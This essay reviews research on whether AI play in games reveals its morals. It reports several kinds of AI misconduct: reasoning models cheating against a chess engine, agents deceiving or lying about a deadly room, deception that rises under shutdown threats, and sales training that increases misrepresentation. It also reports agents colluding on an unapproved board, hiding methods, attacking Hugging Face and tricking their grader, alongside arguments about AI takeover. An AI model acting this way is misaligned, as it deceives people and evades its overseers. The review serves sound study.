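They then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about the future in the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which was not part of this training. This suggests that the kind of reasoning matters more than whether the model reasons. But 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning.

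Llama-3.3-70B's results varied widely between studies. It cooperated in 19.9% of Affonso's trials, gave 94% of its tokens in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, and cooperated in nearly every prisoner's dilemma round in *The Memory Curse* whenever it could see any history. Affonso announced when the game would end, while Liu and colleagues told the model to think of the long run. Each rate depends partly on the instructions the model was given.

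The partners stayed the same in all these matches. Liu and colleagues also cite CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, as evidence that cooperation declines further when partners change between rounds.

### Before and after post-training

Most of the models in these studies had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven open models: the base version, an intermediate version trained to imitate example answers, and a final version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds and could see either two or 40 past rounds.

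In the six games with two choices, the longer history reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point for the base versions, 8 for the intermediate versions and 11 for the final versions. With 40 rounds of history, the base versions cooperated most in all six. In the seventh game, where players claim sums of money and the lower claim earns a bonus, post-training instead led to higher, more cooperative claims.

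Some of the loss in cooperation after post-training may come from a better grasp of incentives rather than from selfishness. In one game, a player could give up points to benefit two others. The base versions gave 54.3% of the time, whether each point they gave up produced 2.4 points for the others or only 1.1. A rate near one-half that stays the same despite such a large change in benefits looks more like indifference to the rules, or a failure to follow them, than like generosity. The post-trained versions gave less often when giving did less good, though the change was small, from 11.7% to 8.7%.

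In these seven open model families, developers' later training usually reduced cooperation over long games. Affonso's suggestion that such training produces cooperative models may therefore hold only at some companies.

The difference between the intermediate and final versions also changed when the researchers switched from single decisions to repeated play. In another test, they gave models identical records of past rounds and varied only whether the instructions described a final round or a game that might continue, and this changed the models' choices. A model's answer to a single dilemma is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a partner in repeated play.

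## Does play in games reveal a system's morals?

Games permit some conduct that would be wrong elsewhere. A poker player who bets heavily on a worthless hand is trying to mislead the other players, but they have no grounds for complaint because they chose a game that allows bluffing and may bluff too. Skilled bluffing therefore shows that a program can deceive, but not whether it would deceive someone who had not agreed to play.

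The same caution applies to the social dilemmas in which language models defected. The points they took from a partner had no value outside the game, and the partner was usually a program. A model that defects there may be selfish, or it may have treated the task as collecting points.

Conduct that the rules don't excuse would be better evidence of a system's morals. A player might break the rules, for instance by looking at another player's cards. It might harm people who aren't playing, as a factory does when it undercuts its competitors by dumping waste in a river. Or it might keep behaving the same way after the game ends, so that a model trained to bluff at poker also deceives a customer who asks about a refund. In each case, someone suffers a harm that they never agreed to risk.

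Even then, play reveals a system's morals only if the system understands what it is doing, since a model that misreads the rules can break them by accident. It also matters whether somebody told it to behave that way, because a model that plays a ruthless general on request is following an instruction, as an actor does.

### Cheating at chess

AlphaZero could not have cheated, because every action open to it was a chess move. A language model with access to a computer can take other actions. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, told several models to beat a chess engine far too strong for them. Some of the reasoning models cheated in a substantial share of their games without encouragement. Older models without built-in reasoning generally cheated only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

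Cheating at chess is better evidence of a system's morals than bluffing, since no version of chess allows it. But the models were told to win, and a model could have assumed that the whole computer was part of the puzzle. A clearer test would be to tell the models that only legal moves count and see which ones still cheat. The result also has little to do with skill at chess, because a player who can win honestly has no need to cheat.

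An AI agent that hides how it solved a task probably recognized that people would object to its method, so an innocent misunderstanding is less likely. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident that the evaluation group METR investigated in 2026. Roughly 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unapproved message board, and some tested ways to hide how they had obtained their solutions to tasks.

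### Harm inside a story

Researchers can also build a game with harmful choices in its plot. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) describes one such test, MACHIAVELLI, as a measure of how well models balance ethics with performance. Pan and colleagues made it in 2023 from 134 text adventures, in which the player reads a scene and picks what to do next. Labels on the scenes record whether a choice deceives someone, injures someone or gains power. An agent earns points for reaching the story's goals, so researchers can compare its points with the harm it did.

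Pan and colleagues found some tension between scoring points and behaving morally. Agents trained to collect points tended to do more harm, but methods that steered agents towards better conduct reduced that harm. The researchers concluded that an agent could be both competent and moral. The models they tested are now several generations old.

The victims in these stories are also fictional. A person who poisons the captain in a pirate story to see what happens next reveals very little about themselves, and the same may be true of a model.

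According to *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), *MoralSim*, a 2025 test by Backmann and colleagues, places the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in morally charged settings, such as deciding whether to contribute to protections for users. GPT-4o-mini chose the moral option most often and Qwen3-235B least often, but no model chose it consistently when its incentives favored the other option. Unlike games that label the choices only "Option A" and "Option B", these settings include people outside the game whom a selfish choice would harm.

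### Nuclear crises in which nobody conceded

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the most widely reported test of this kind, had far higher imaginary stakes, with language models playing the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in total, six between each pair of models and one by each model against a copy of itself.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1000, with 0 for returning to the starting positions and 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons. The models saw descriptions of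 the options but not the scores.

Over 329 turns, the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none picked any of the eight options below zero, the mildest of which was a minimal concession. The most accommodating action they took was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

| | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
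|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

News reports of the study often quoted a figure of 95%, but for different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used it for threats, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) used it for the use of nuclear weapons. Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95%.

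#### Accidents and the rule for winning

The last column of the table overstates what GPT-5.2 chose. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne added accidents that had a 5–15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more severe. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, after it had chosen lesser nuclear options. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

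A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only escalate the conflict, and counts 46 of them. It also points out that Payne described GPT-5.2 as willing to reach the top of the scale, although GPT-5.2 never chose to. These are fair criticisms of the escalation figures. But they don't explain the lack of concessions, because accidents affected only nuclear-level actions and so could not have replaced a concession.

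The rule for winning is a better explanation. Whichever side took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points ended the game. Payne states that one side's gain was the other's loss. Conceding therefore meant losing territory almost by definition, and the game gave no reward for peace. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signals in 40 turns, yet the game still had a winner and a loser.

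Payne compares the simultaneous moves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but mutual restraint brought no joint gain here because the players could only divide a fixed amount of territory. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner. The models took this contest into account. Claude, for example, once wrote that a territorial lead of 3.98 put it close to total victory. A player who wants to win such a game has almost no reason to concede, whatever it thinks of nuclear war.

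#### Playing a character

The models also played assigned roles. One leader's profile described a cunning, unpredictable man with a high tolerance for risk, whose decision-making style was "intuitive with bravado". Gemini quoted that phrase when it explained why it acted unpredictably, so the explanation is weak evidence about Gemini's own character.

Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own habits in either role. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but weaker evidence that their overall aggression comes from the models themselves, since the scenarios could have made all three more aggressive.

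Deception in games is similarly hard to interpret. In a game that required players to announce an action and choose one separately, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the middle range they were more severe than announced 70% of the time. Payne calls this cunning, but the rules allowed actions to differ from announcements, so a false announcement was as legal as a bluff in poker.

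GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is harder to dismiss. Its typical highest action rose from 175 on Payne's scale in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made it reluctant to escalate, but that enough pressure could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this, and that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other details of the scenario may also have affected the result. Either way, anyone who had watched only the games without a deadline would have badly misjudged how GPT-5.2 would play with one.

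#### From the simulation to real crises

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson expected escalation because of earlier studies, including Payne's, but the two states avoided war over several turns, although they did stage nuclear demonstrations. One peaceful game doesn't outweigh 21 violent ones, but it does suggest that the set-up has a large influence on the outcome.

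An article in War on the Rocks questions what a wargame without people can measure. It argues that wargame data are fundamentally human, because players bring professional knowledge, unspoken beliefs and a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers. Payne, who does not propose that language models should decide on nuclear war, is more concerned with models that advise people in a crisis, but the simulation did not test advice. He also says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

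### A game that honest players can win

In Casey and colleagues' game, a player can reach the top score without deceiving anyone. Four agents must choose among four rooms. Three contain food and the fourth is the death room. One agent, the informed agent, knows which room is deadly, and the other three don't know that anyone has this information. The agents exchange messages for 35 seconds and then have another 35 seconds to commit to a room.

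An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points. Two agents in the same food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. Any agent in the death room scores −1.

If everybody avoids the death room, four agents must share three food rooms. They can score at most 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, an average of 1.5 each. If one agent enters the death room and the others spread out, the group's total falls to 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5, but each of the three survivors gets 2. The informed agent therefore has a modest incentive to let someone else die, although it can also warn the others and still claim a room.

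Casey and colleagues tested eight models as the informed agent, in 49 games each. They defined deception broadly, including keeping quiet while others remain in danger. By that definition, the informed agent was deceptive in 73% of games. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 were deceptive in every game, GPT-5.6 Sol in 90% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more honest than the less capable ones.

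The models also deceived in different ways. Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games. Grok more often stayed silent or went along with a plan that put someone else there, which it did in 69% of its games. Someone who counts only active deception would judge Grok much less harshly on these figures. The informed agent was also told that its knowledge was secret. A model might reasonably take that as a request to keep the secret, which could excuse silence but not luring another player into the room.

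#### Why honesty changed so little

The informed agent gained almost no advantage from deception. It ended up alone in a food room in 91% of games, and whether it was honest or deceptive made little difference. Honesty also did little to help the other agents. When the informed agent named the death room, at least one other agent still entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% when the room was not named.

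Distrust seems to be part of the reason. Among agents that received an honest warning, 44% of those that questioned it went into the death room, compared with 21% of those that did not. The agents being warned had no reason to think that anyone knew which room was deadly, so a warning could look like an attempt to drive others away from a good room.

In another version, everyone knew that one player had the information, but not which one. Deception fell from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Opus 5. When the informed agent was honest, the share of games in which someone else entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%.

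Casey and colleagues suspect that the other agents pressured the informed one by asking who knew. Fable 5 and Grok remained highly deceptive, and some models now told direct lies. These lies appeared in 42 games, up from one, and in 39 of them the informed agent denied having the information. Grok accounted for 28 of the 42. Lying in answer to a direct question is more serious than staying silent, though the rules still allow it.

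#### A fatal room

The researchers also tried telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Opus 5's deception rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%. If the models had regarded the other players as beings who could really die, this warning should have changed their behavior a great deal.

Its small effect could mean that the models are indifferent to causing deaths, or that they understood that nobody dies in a game. Casey and colleagues accept that deception was rational here, because every agent was told to maximise its score, and that a model may take consequences more seriously in real use. They still expect the results to be relevant outside the game, since many real tasks also give an agent a goal and information that others lack. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a test with real tasks.

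The goal of winning does not always lead a model to lie, and a threat of shutdown can have a much larger effect. *Lying to Win* (2026) measured deception by three older models under different instructions. None of them deceived when the instructions mentioned no threat. When the instructions defined what counted as losing, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived in 1.28% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 0.32%. When the instructions threatened the models with shutdown, the rates rose to 26.72% and 42%. GPT-4o stayed at zero throughout.

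### Training to win customers

All these tests examined models that had already been trained. To find out whether competition can make a model behave worse, researchers have to train it to win and compare its conduct before and after. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news events.

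For each product, candidate or event, a model wrote two messages. Another language model played 20 different people, who each commented on both messages and picked a favourite. The simpler training method made the first model more likely to write messages like the one the majority preferred. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

The trained models became somewhat more persuasive. After training with text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's 55.9% of the time in simulation, and real people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The table shows the percentage of messages that a checking model flagged for each problem before and after this training.

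| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

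Misconduct increased in nine of the ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. The simulated buyers saw only the pitches, so they could not penalise invented claims, and training rewarded whatever persuaded them, true or not.

The increases are smaller than the paper's summary makes them seem. The 188.6% rise it reports in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. The summary also pairs the 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

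El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographics such as age and income instead of personal biographies. Populist language and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19.3% and 18% respectively. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Some of the harm therefore depends on the audience.

El and Zou looked for misconduct only in the tasks they had trained the models on. Their experiment shows that training to win can make a model less honest while it competes, but they did not test whether the same model lies more when it answers an ordinary question. Selling also differs from games like poker, because customers have not agreed to let the seller deceive them.

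### From one bad habit to many

Behavior that a model learns in one task can spread to unrelated ones. El and Zou cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to give harmful or deceptive answers in other areas. In the best-known version, the examples were computer code with security holes that the model did not mention to the user. After this training, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

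If training on insecure code can have this effect, training on poker might too. *AI Deception* (2023), the survey in which Park and colleagues disputed Cicero's honesty, said that deception tends to emerge when systems train on competitive games such as Diplomacy, StarCraft II and poker. It recommended studying collaborative games instead. However, most of the systems it discussed could play only one game, so they could not deceive anyone outside it.

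Learning poker could corrupt a language model, but one of Betley and colleagues' comparisons gives some reason to doubt that it would. They trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. That copy did not develop the broader misconduct. The meaning of the act in its context seems to have mattered more than the act itself. Bluffing among players who all expect it is more like writing insecure code for the class than like hiding a security hole from a user.

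This is only an analogy, but researchers could test it by training a language model on poker or a similar game and then measuring how honestly it treats people who aren't playing. The self-play studies described earlier had suitable models, but they reported results for reasoning, teamwork and play, not for honesty outside the game.

### Training on moral rewards

Training might also improve a model's conduct. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian reward gave the model the sum of both players' points. Another reward penalised it for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

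With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), the utilitarian reward makes cooperation, rather than defection, the better choice whatever the partner does. Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating earns 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting earns 5 + 0 = 5. Against a partner who defects, cooperating earns 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting earns 1 + 1 = 2. The other reward leaves the model free to defect against a partner who has just defected.

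Tennant and colleagues found that this training could replace a selfish strategy the model had already learned, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other games with two players and two choices. These games are similar to the ones used in training, so the transfer is limited. Like the networks that Spiliopoulos trained on Stag Hunts, a model that has learned to prefer one kind of answer could look moral in many similar games without distinguishing between them.

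Lu, Chen and Hansen tried a different moral theory in July 2025, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They trained models on examples of an agent that partly asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. The agent values an action at

(1 − κ) × its own payoff + κ × its payoff if both players did the same

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the moral question. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ, while cooperating is worth 3. Cooperation is better once κ is above one half. A small set of examples was enough to shift the models' behaviour in the intended direction. The researchers then tried them on dilemmas about self-driving cars and on setting prices, and the preferences they had trained affected the outcomes there too. These tasks are further from the training games than another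 table of payoffs would be.

Casey and colleagues tested the opposite direction, whether honesty training outside games carries over to conduct inside one. They used an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, which was deceptive in 86% of its games as the informed agent. A version trained to give honest answers under pressure was deceptive in 6%. Another method, which shifts the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty, reduced deception to zero at its strongest setting. Researchers had developed both methods on questions about a model's own statements that didn't involve a death room.

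The honest versions got a food room to themselves less often. The original model did so in 80% of games, the trained version in 37% and the most strongly adjusted one in 27%. Casey and colleagues attribute this mainly to the change in behaviour, though they can't rule out some loss of ability. The other agents in these games were also quick to act on a warning. The adjusted model protected them better than the trained one did. Its warnings were longer, and no agent entered the death room after them. The other agents doubted the trained model's short warnings more often, and in 22% of its games at least one of them went in anyway.

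## Do game results show that advanced AI will be ruthless or cooperative?

None of these experiments involved an AI system far more capable than people at everything, so claims about how such a system would behave must rely on argument. Some writers cite chess engines to argue that it would be ruthless, while others cite repeated games to argue that it would cooperate. Still others deny that skill at strategy determines an AI's aims.

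### From chess engines to ruthless machines

The case for ruthlessness has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A chess engine pursues victory without regard for its opponent.
2. A powerful AI would pursue its goals as effectively as an engine pursues checkmate.
3. Therefore it would pursue them without regard for people.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI smarter than humanity as a whole would kill everyone. They make two points by analogy with the chess engine Stockfish.

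Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the book separates hard calls (predicting the exact course of events) from easy calls (predicting the outcome). For example, nobody can predict the moves Stockfish will play against you, but it's easy to predict that you will lose.

The book describes Stockfish as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces and lays traps, as Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, defines wanting as reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, despite obstacles and changing circumstances. The word isn't meant to imply that Stockfish has feelings. Soares gives the same account of chess in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. An engine that wins however its opponent moves is steering the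 board towards checkmate.

Both points are about an AI's competence, not the outcomes it would seek. Stockfish tries to reach checkmate because people built it to win at chess. If they reversed the sign of its score, the same search would try to lose just as skilfully. It also considers only moves within the game, so it does nothing to stop an opponent from knocking the pieces off the board.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI's competence doesn't determine its goals. They expect AI to be indifferent to people because they think training tends to produce strange goals that nobody intended. They support this claim with the example of evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but left people craving ice cream. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Whether advanced AI will be ruthless depends on who is right about training,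 which can't be determined from a chess engine's results.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a different objection, that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their premise by defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. A system could understand a great deal without acting on it. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it is only somewhat reassuring, because companies are deliberately building AI systems that act.

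### Byrnes on reinforcement learning and search

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn roughly as brains do, bases his argument for ruthlessness on how programs choose their actions rather than on an analogy. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he argues that reinforcement learning and search find whatever actions score best on a reward function, including actions the programmers never imagined. Programmers have to write that function as code, and nobody knows how to write one that would lead to good results if a powerful AI maximized it ruthlessly. Byrnes concludes that an AI built this way would by default not care whether people live or die.

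One of Byrnes's examples is a program that a graduate student produced to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, using an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful programs. It played moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. Byrnes considers such programs harmless because they have no model of the real world. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he says he is happy for ruthless AI to play chess.

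The tic-tac-toe program is good evidence that search ignores limits that nobody wrote down, but the claim that nobody can write a safe reward needs other support. Byrnes thinks the human brain also chooses actions by reinforcement learning and search, but that evolution gave people social instincts that keep most of them from being ruthless. On his account, ruthlessness comes from combining these methods with the kinds of reward that programmers know how to write, such as AlphaZero's, which counted only the result of the game.

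Cooperation among agents trained on a shared score doesn't refute his view. The cooks in the kitchen experiments helped their partners because soup earned points for both. If an agent could make more soup by shutting its partner out of the kitchen, the same training would teach it to do that.

Byrnes mostly exempts today's language models, because he thinks they get their abilities from imitating human writing, and the humans they imitate are mostly not ruthless. But he suspects that the reinforcement learning developers add afterwards makes models somewhat more ruthless. The drop in cooperation that Li and Shirado found in reasoning models fits this, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed.

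A commenter on Byrnes's LessWrong post argued that character training, which teaches a model to act as a decent character would, could probably keep language-model agents safe even as they become more goal-directed. Byrnes answered that an AI able to invent new fields of science would have to keep learning without human examples. It would need an objective for choosing which new ideas to keep, and he thinks this objective would gradually replace the decency it had learned from people. Nobody has built such a system, and Byrnes doubts that a language model could ever become one.

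Another reply is that developers need not build such a system. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that strange motives are a serious problem mainly in an AI that pursues long-term results and optimizes for them extremely hard, and that safe AI does not need to pursue results this way. This weakens the argument as it applies to AI of intermediate ability, provided developers resist the commercial appeal of more ambitious systems.

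### From repeated games to cooperative machines

The opposite argument is that cooperation achieves more than exploitation in the long run, and that a capable strategist will realize this. If so, a sufficiently intelligent AI would cooperate whatever its goals were.

Its best-known evidence comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 and later described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited experts to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the first tournament, 14 programs and one that chose at random played one another and copies of themselves in matches of 200 rounds. The payoffs were the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier.

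Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points per match, when steady cooperation would have earned 600. The top eight programs never defected first. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, many from people who had studied what won before, and tit-for-tat won again.

Tit-for-tat won without outscoring its partner in any match. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it can at best tie. It won overall because it and its partners usually both scored well, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. This strategy would fail in chess, where a program can win only by beating its opponent.

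The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to AI in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), arguing that people should care less about whether robots share human values than about whether robots and people live under the same law. If robots needed that law to keep the peace among themselves, they would have a reason to respect human property too.

#### When cooperation stops paying

Axelrod's programs met repeatedly, had equal power and received a record of every move their partner made. Cooperation may stop being advantageous if any of these conditions is missing.

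Repeated contact would give an AI no reason to cooperate if it expected to escape human control permanently, since it would have no later rounds to lose.

Equal power matters because it makes punishment hurt. Let P be what a player still earns per round after cooperation has broken down. With δ for the chance of another round, the earlier condition for cooperating under grim trigger becomes

δ ≥ 2/(5 − P)

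When P is 1, as in Axelrod's game, the required chance is 50%, as before. If a stronger player could still earn 2.5 points a round on its own, the chance would have to be 80%. At 3 points or more, that player would do at least as well alone as through mutual cooperation, so cooperating wouldn't be worthwhile however long the game lasted.

Detection matters less if the players are likely to keep meeting. Suppose the partner notices a defection with probability d, and then never cooperates again. Defecting brings 2 extra points now and risks 2 points in every later round, so with P back at 1, cooperation is the better choice when

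d ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

If another round is 90% likely, an 11% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, but if another round is only 60% likely, the chance must be 67%. This assumes that the partner never mistakes cooperation for cheating. Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes misread a move can fall into long runs of retaliation.

In reply to this argument, Byrnes agrees that AI systems will at first profit from being cooperative and that companies will make money from them. But he expects them to become so numerous and capable that they could run the world without people. He thinks that by then, only AI that cared about people for their own sake would keep treating them well. He also doubts that AI systems would need human law to deal with one another, since they might inspect each other's workings before signing a contract, work in groups of copies, or jointly design a successor.

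Under the principle of comparative advantage, trade benefits both sides even when one is better at producing everything. Economists might cite this as a reason to expect advanced AI to trade with people, but it doesn't show that the stronger side will prefer trading to taking. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that the principle didn't guarantee horses would be safe once cars arrived. The comparison may exaggerate the danger, however, because people can negotiate and own property, which horses couldn't do.

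Axelrod's results are therefore good evidence that a selfish strategist will often cooperate with partners it needs, but they can't show how it would treat people once it no longer needed them.

### Ability and aims

Another view is that an AI's ability and aims can vary independently, so nobody can infer its aims from its ability. On this view, developers must train and measure cooperation separately from ability.

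The usual form of the premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

*Orthogonality*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, defends the thesis with an example about tiny titanium cubes. A person who badly needed money could work out how to produce as many cubes as possible. In another mind, the same calculations could directly control its actions, and it would make cubes for no further reason. Greater intelligence would improve its methods without giving it a reason to stop. A test of moral knowledge, such as a written ethics exam, might not reveal the problem, because the mind could work out which action is best without being moved to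 take it.

The main weakness of the thesis is that it only addresses what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes some advocates for jumping from the possibility of unfriendly AI to its likelihood. Developers don't pick a mind at random from all possible minds, and a training method might link ability and aims, for instance by teaching both from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the thesis leaves open which goals are easy to instil.

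This objection defeats the thesis as a prediction of disaster, but not as a reason to measure a system's aims separately from its ability. If the two can vary independently, a high score for ability can't show that the aims are good. Experiments such as Affonso's, in which models with similar strategic scores cooperated at very different rates, can test how often that happens.

Dafoe and colleagues argue, without relying on Bostrom, that cooperation should be studied separately. They divide the abilities it requires into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as rules and reputation systems. Research on two-player zero-sum games develops some of the ability to understand other agents, but little of the other three.

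They also warn that these abilities have harmful uses. An agent that understands what others believe can deceive them more easily. Agents that cooperate well may collude against everyone else, as companies do when they fix prices. A high score for cooperative skill therefore does not guarantee good conduct either.

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that developers have financial reasons to make AI agents strategic and hard to exploit, as well as friendly. For example, a shop assistant that gives every customer a discount is pleasant but loses money. The foundation expects the market to take care of tasks in which everyone wants the same thing, and worries more about situations in which interests partly conflict.

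### Do chess players cooperate less?

Studies of children who are taught chess partly test whether competitive skill changes anything else. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2016) combined 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren and found modest average gains in mathematics, reading and general cognitive skills. But hardly any of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the children may have benefited from novelty or extra attention. In a 2017 review, Sala and Gobet found that better-designed studies tended to show smaller effects. Jerrim and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial in 100 English primary schools and found no improvement in mathematics a year after the lessons ended.

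These studies measured abilities. Two experiments with the centipede game come closer to measuring conduct. Two players take turns either to stop the game or to pass, and the total to be shared doubles with each pass. In the version that Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij used in *Field Centipedes* (2009), the payoffs in euros were:

| Game stops at turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
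| First player | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 64 | 32 | 256 |
| Second player | 1 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 128 | 64 |

At turn 6, the second player gets 128 euros by stopping and 64 by passing, so they should stop. By backward induction, the first player should stop at turn 1, which leaves the players with 4 euros and 1 euro.

Most people pass at least once. Two studies give conflicting evidence on whether chess makes people less cooperative. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that 69% of the chess players they recruited at tournaments stopped at the first turn, as did every grandmaster who moved first. When Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff ran the game with another group of strong players for *Checkmate* (2011), only about 4% stopped at the first turn, and none of the grandmasters did.

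Levitt and colleagues also had their players try Race to 100, a zero-sum game in which two people take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who reaches 90 is sure to win, and reasoning backwards shows that the same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10. Many of the chess players worked this out, but those who did were not systematically more likely to stop early in the centipede game, where both players could gain.

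The two experiments conflict sharply, and the players' expectations may be part of the reason. If the chance q that the second player will pass is above one in seven, the first player does better on average by passing once and stopping at turn 3 than by stopping immediately (16q + 2(1 − q) > 4 when q > 1/7). A grandmaster who stops immediately may expect other chess players to do the same. In a laboratory experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, students hardly ever stopped at the first turn against other students, but about 30% did against chess players. They stopped more often because they expected chess players to act differently from students, not because they themselves had become more selfish or better at chess.

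### Cooperation against outsiders

Cooperation can also be a way to harm others. In a 2004 anniversary version of Axelrod's tournament, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. The team had designed some of them to sacrifice their own scores to raise a teammate's, and to defect against everyone else. It took the top three places.

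In July 2026, the AI agents that coordinated on an unapproved message board did something similar without permission. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart while testing them on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning for METR. The attack grew out of a joint effort to trick the program that the agents thought would grade them.

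By several ordinary standards, the agents cooperated well. They divided up the work, shared what they learned and developed rules for using common resources, although they sometimes came into conflict. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that none could have reached alone.

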